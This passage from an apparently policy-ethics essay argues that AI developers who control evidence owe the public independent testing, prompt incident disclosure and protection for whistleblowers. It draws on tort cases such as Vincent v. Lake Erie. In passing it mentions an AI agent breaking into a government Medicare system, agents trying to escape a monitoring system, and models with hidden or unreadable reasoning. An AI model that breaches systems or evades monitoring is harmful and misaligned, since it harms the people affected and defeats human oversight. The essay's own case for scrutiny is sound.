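It is also impossible to prove what a banned researcher would have found. Courts have faced a similar problem in medical negligence cases. The Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, quotes a ruling on whether a patient must prove that a later doctor would have acted on a correct diagnosis, even if that doctor testified otherwise. The court thought this requirement would add an inappropriate burden. Likewise, the public shouldn't have to prove that a researcher would have found the fault and persuaded people to act on it. It should be enough to show that she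 was competent and looking in the right place.

With this comparison, the interference argument avoids the problem that Ferguson raised, since a government can't make Vault owe more by neglecting its own testers. But the argument has the opposite defect, because less capable outsiders lose less by being shut out, and so Vault owes them less. The vulnerability argument helps here, because a public without any capable testers needs the facts most.

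### Hidden reasoning

A company that shows customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought isn't obviously interfering with them, since they never had the full text. It comes closer to interfering when it threatens to close the accounts of people who find a way to extract that text.

The evidence argument is stronger here, because a company that hides the chain of thought withholds some of the best evidence about whether its safety tests work. The fear that competitors will train on the text is a reason to hide it from customers, some of whom are competitors, but not from an evaluator that sells no models. METR's pilot with four companies showed that evaluators can have such access. A company that regularly gives independent evaluators this access has met much of its extra duty, even if customers still see only summaries.

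A company could also build a model that reasons in a form nobody can read. It would then have no text to hide, but, like the motel with no lifeguard, it would have given up evidence about a risk it imposes on others. The evidence argument applies to that choice too, though the company may have a good reason for it, such as making the model much more capable.

### A restricted model and a damaged dock

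Restricted release is harder to judge, because it can protect the public. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, it kept the model from attackers as well as from researchers. Even if this was the right decision, Anthropic might owe something to the people who could no longer check its claims.

The Vermont dock case came up in another dispute about a boat in a storm, *Vincent v. Lake Erie*. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when the wind rose to 50 miles an hour. Leaving would have been very unwise, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage.

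The Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it still made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately let the dock be damaged to save the ship. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the owner would have owed nothing. The court compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can.

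If the court was right, a firm can be justified in doing something and still have to compensate other people for the losses it causes. A firm that keeps researchers away from a dangerous model may be in this position. It can't sensibly pay them for what they might have found, but it can arrange for somebody trustworthy to do the checking that they can't.

Unlike the dock's owners, who sued over their own property, researchers don't own Anthropic's model, so their claim, or the public's, has to rest on the evidence argument instead. The shipowner was also protecting its own ship, while Anthropic's restriction partly protected the people it shut out. This should reduce what Anthropic owes, but not to nothing, because the company also benefits when fewer outsiders can contradict it.

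Two judges dissented in *Vincent*. They thought that someone who builds a dock and agrees to let a ship use it takes the risk of storm damage. A developer could make a similar argument against customers who accepted its terms of service, but not against the general public, who made no such agreement.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a "disclosure ladder" that would suit this kind of case. If material is too dangerous to publish, researchers can share it with vetted outsiders who agree to handle it responsibly. If even that is too risky, they can announce that they are withholding something and explain why, then release it once the danger has fallen. By this standard Anthropic did fairly well with Mythos Preview, since it announced the model and let AISI test it and publish the results. Vault would do worse if it restricted a model for equally good reasons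 but let nobody else examine it. The more dangerous Vault says its model is, the more other people need an independent examination of it.

This argument could encourage firms to publish their weights, which would end much of the public's dependence but also give attackers the model, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 did. The argument assumes that Glass's testing adds no danger, and the same can't be assumed of publishing weights. A firm that publishes has less of a duty to arrange access, but more of a duty to make sure beforehand that publication is safe, because it can't take the weights back, so overall it may owe the public more than Vault does.

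For most purposes, only a few capable groups with no stake in the result need to be able to test a model. So when a model has dangerous abilities, Glass's secure servers are a better example to follow than open weights.

### Approval of evaluators' reports

Of the four practices, requiring evaluators to get the developer's approval for their reports is the clearest case of interference. An evaluator may have found a fault and be ready to warn people, and the developer can block the warning. OpenAI had this power over METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, though there is no sign that the company used it to hide a danger.

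The developer can reply that the evaluator agreed to these terms, and that the developer could have refused access altogether. If it had a right to refuse, it seems odd that granting access on conditions should be worse. But a censored report can leave the public worse off than no report, because readers who don't know what the developer cut may trust the model more than they should. And if the evidence argument is right, the developer never had a right to refuse every independent check while exposing people to the risk. The evaluator's agreement doesn't change this, because the evaluator can't give up a claim that belongs to the public.

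A developer has good reasons to read a report before it comes out, since evaluators make mistakes and may describe a weakness that attackers could use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests giving developers a limited time to identify factual errors and request redactions, while evaluators keep editorial control. The developer would then have to persuade the evaluator that a redaction is necessary, which it wouldn't have to do if it had the right to approve the report.

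### Silence after an incident

A firm should tell people when its agent has broken into their systems, even if the firm has done nothing to make the public dependent on it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach before it told Services Australia. The agency needed the information to protect itself, so the vulnerability argument alone is enough to show that the delay was wrong. So is the ordinary rule that people should own up to damage they have caused.

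Keeping quiet isn't interference either, unless the firm stops somebody else from speaking. If an evaluator had found the breach and OpenAI had told it to say nothing, that would have been worse than delay.

Creating dependence matters more for incidents that nobody has noticed. When a firm keeps its agents' records to itself, only it can search them, so the evidence argument gives it a duty to search them as well as to report what it happens to find. How much it should search depends on the danger and the cost, which can be very high. But a firm that says a search is too expensive should let someone independent check that claim, as Lange proposes for developers that say they can't afford to monitor harm to users.

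### What heavier duties would require

So "heavier" could mean at least four different things. The table shows how far each argument supports them.

| Extra duty | Vulnerability | Interference | Control of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute access for trusted outsiders | Weakly, since the firm could just tell people the facts | Yes, if the firm shuts out people who could do the tests | Yes |
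| Prompt notice of incidents and dangers | Yes | Only if the firm stops others from giving notice | Yes, with a duty to search for incidents |
| The burden of proof on safety claims | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for staff who speak | Weakly, if staff are the only ones likely to warn people | Yes | Partly, since staff can reveal missing evidence |

Substitute access is only useful if the outsiders are independent. If Vault alone chooses them, it can choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it. The outsiders also need to tell the public something. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be more open with reviewers who agree to keep their reviews confidential. Confidentiality may well produce better reviews, but people exposed to the risk would still know only what the firm told them, unless a regulator saw the results and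 could act on them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a reasonable minimum for a public summary: the main findings, what access the evaluators had, and how uncertain they are.

Governments that don't arrange this are partly to blame for their citizens' dependence. The European Commission can now demand access to models on the European market, and other governments could pass similar laws. But Vault can't excuse itself by objecting that governments should have acted. Goodin points out that the law used to deny compensation to accident victims who had been even slightly careless, and that it has widely replaced that rule with one that divides liability according to each side's contribution. A firm and a passive government can share responsibility in the same way. The objection is even weaker when it concerns people in other countries, since Australians can't vote for the legislators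 in California or Washington who regulate OpenAI. It would be weakest from a firm that had lobbied against the law it says the government should have passed.

A firm should first notify the people affected, promptly and in enough detail for them to fix the problem. It can often wait to tell the public until they have fixed it, because announcing a weakness in a website helps attackers. But the wait should have a fixed limit. In the Medicare case, Services Australia wanted public disclosure to require mutual agreement, which would have let either side delay it indefinitely.

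Putting the burden of proof on a firm matters only when the evidence leaves the question open. Porat and Stein suggest that if neither side can prove its case, a court should rule against the side responsible for the missing evidence. A regulator could use a similar rule before any harm occurs. Suppose Vault says that its monitoring system would catch almost any agent that tried to escape its control, but won't let anyone test the system. The regulator should treat the claim as unproven, not false, and require the precautions that would be sensible if Vault had made no such claim, such as keeping the agents away from important systems. If Glass made the same claim and outsiders could have tested it but chose not to, there would be less reason to hold the uncertainty against Glass.

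A firm that punishes staff for warning outsiders about a danger is like someone who takes away a rescuer's net. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) argues that hiding the existence of dangerous knowledge from the public isn't always appropriate, and that scientists may feel obliged to warn people about threats from machine learning. Protection for staff who give warnings can be limited, because an employee can often say that a danger exists without explaining how to cause it, and can take the details to an evaluator or regulator instead of publishing them.

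Firms need to be able to dismiss people who leak trade secrets, so staff protections can't cover everything employees say. But outsiders need some way to judge a case like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. When the dispute is about contact with safety evaluators, the firm could show its evidence in confidence to an independent reviewer, who would publish only a conclusion. This would protect the secrets and give employees who still have to talk to evaluators a better idea of what they are allowed to say.
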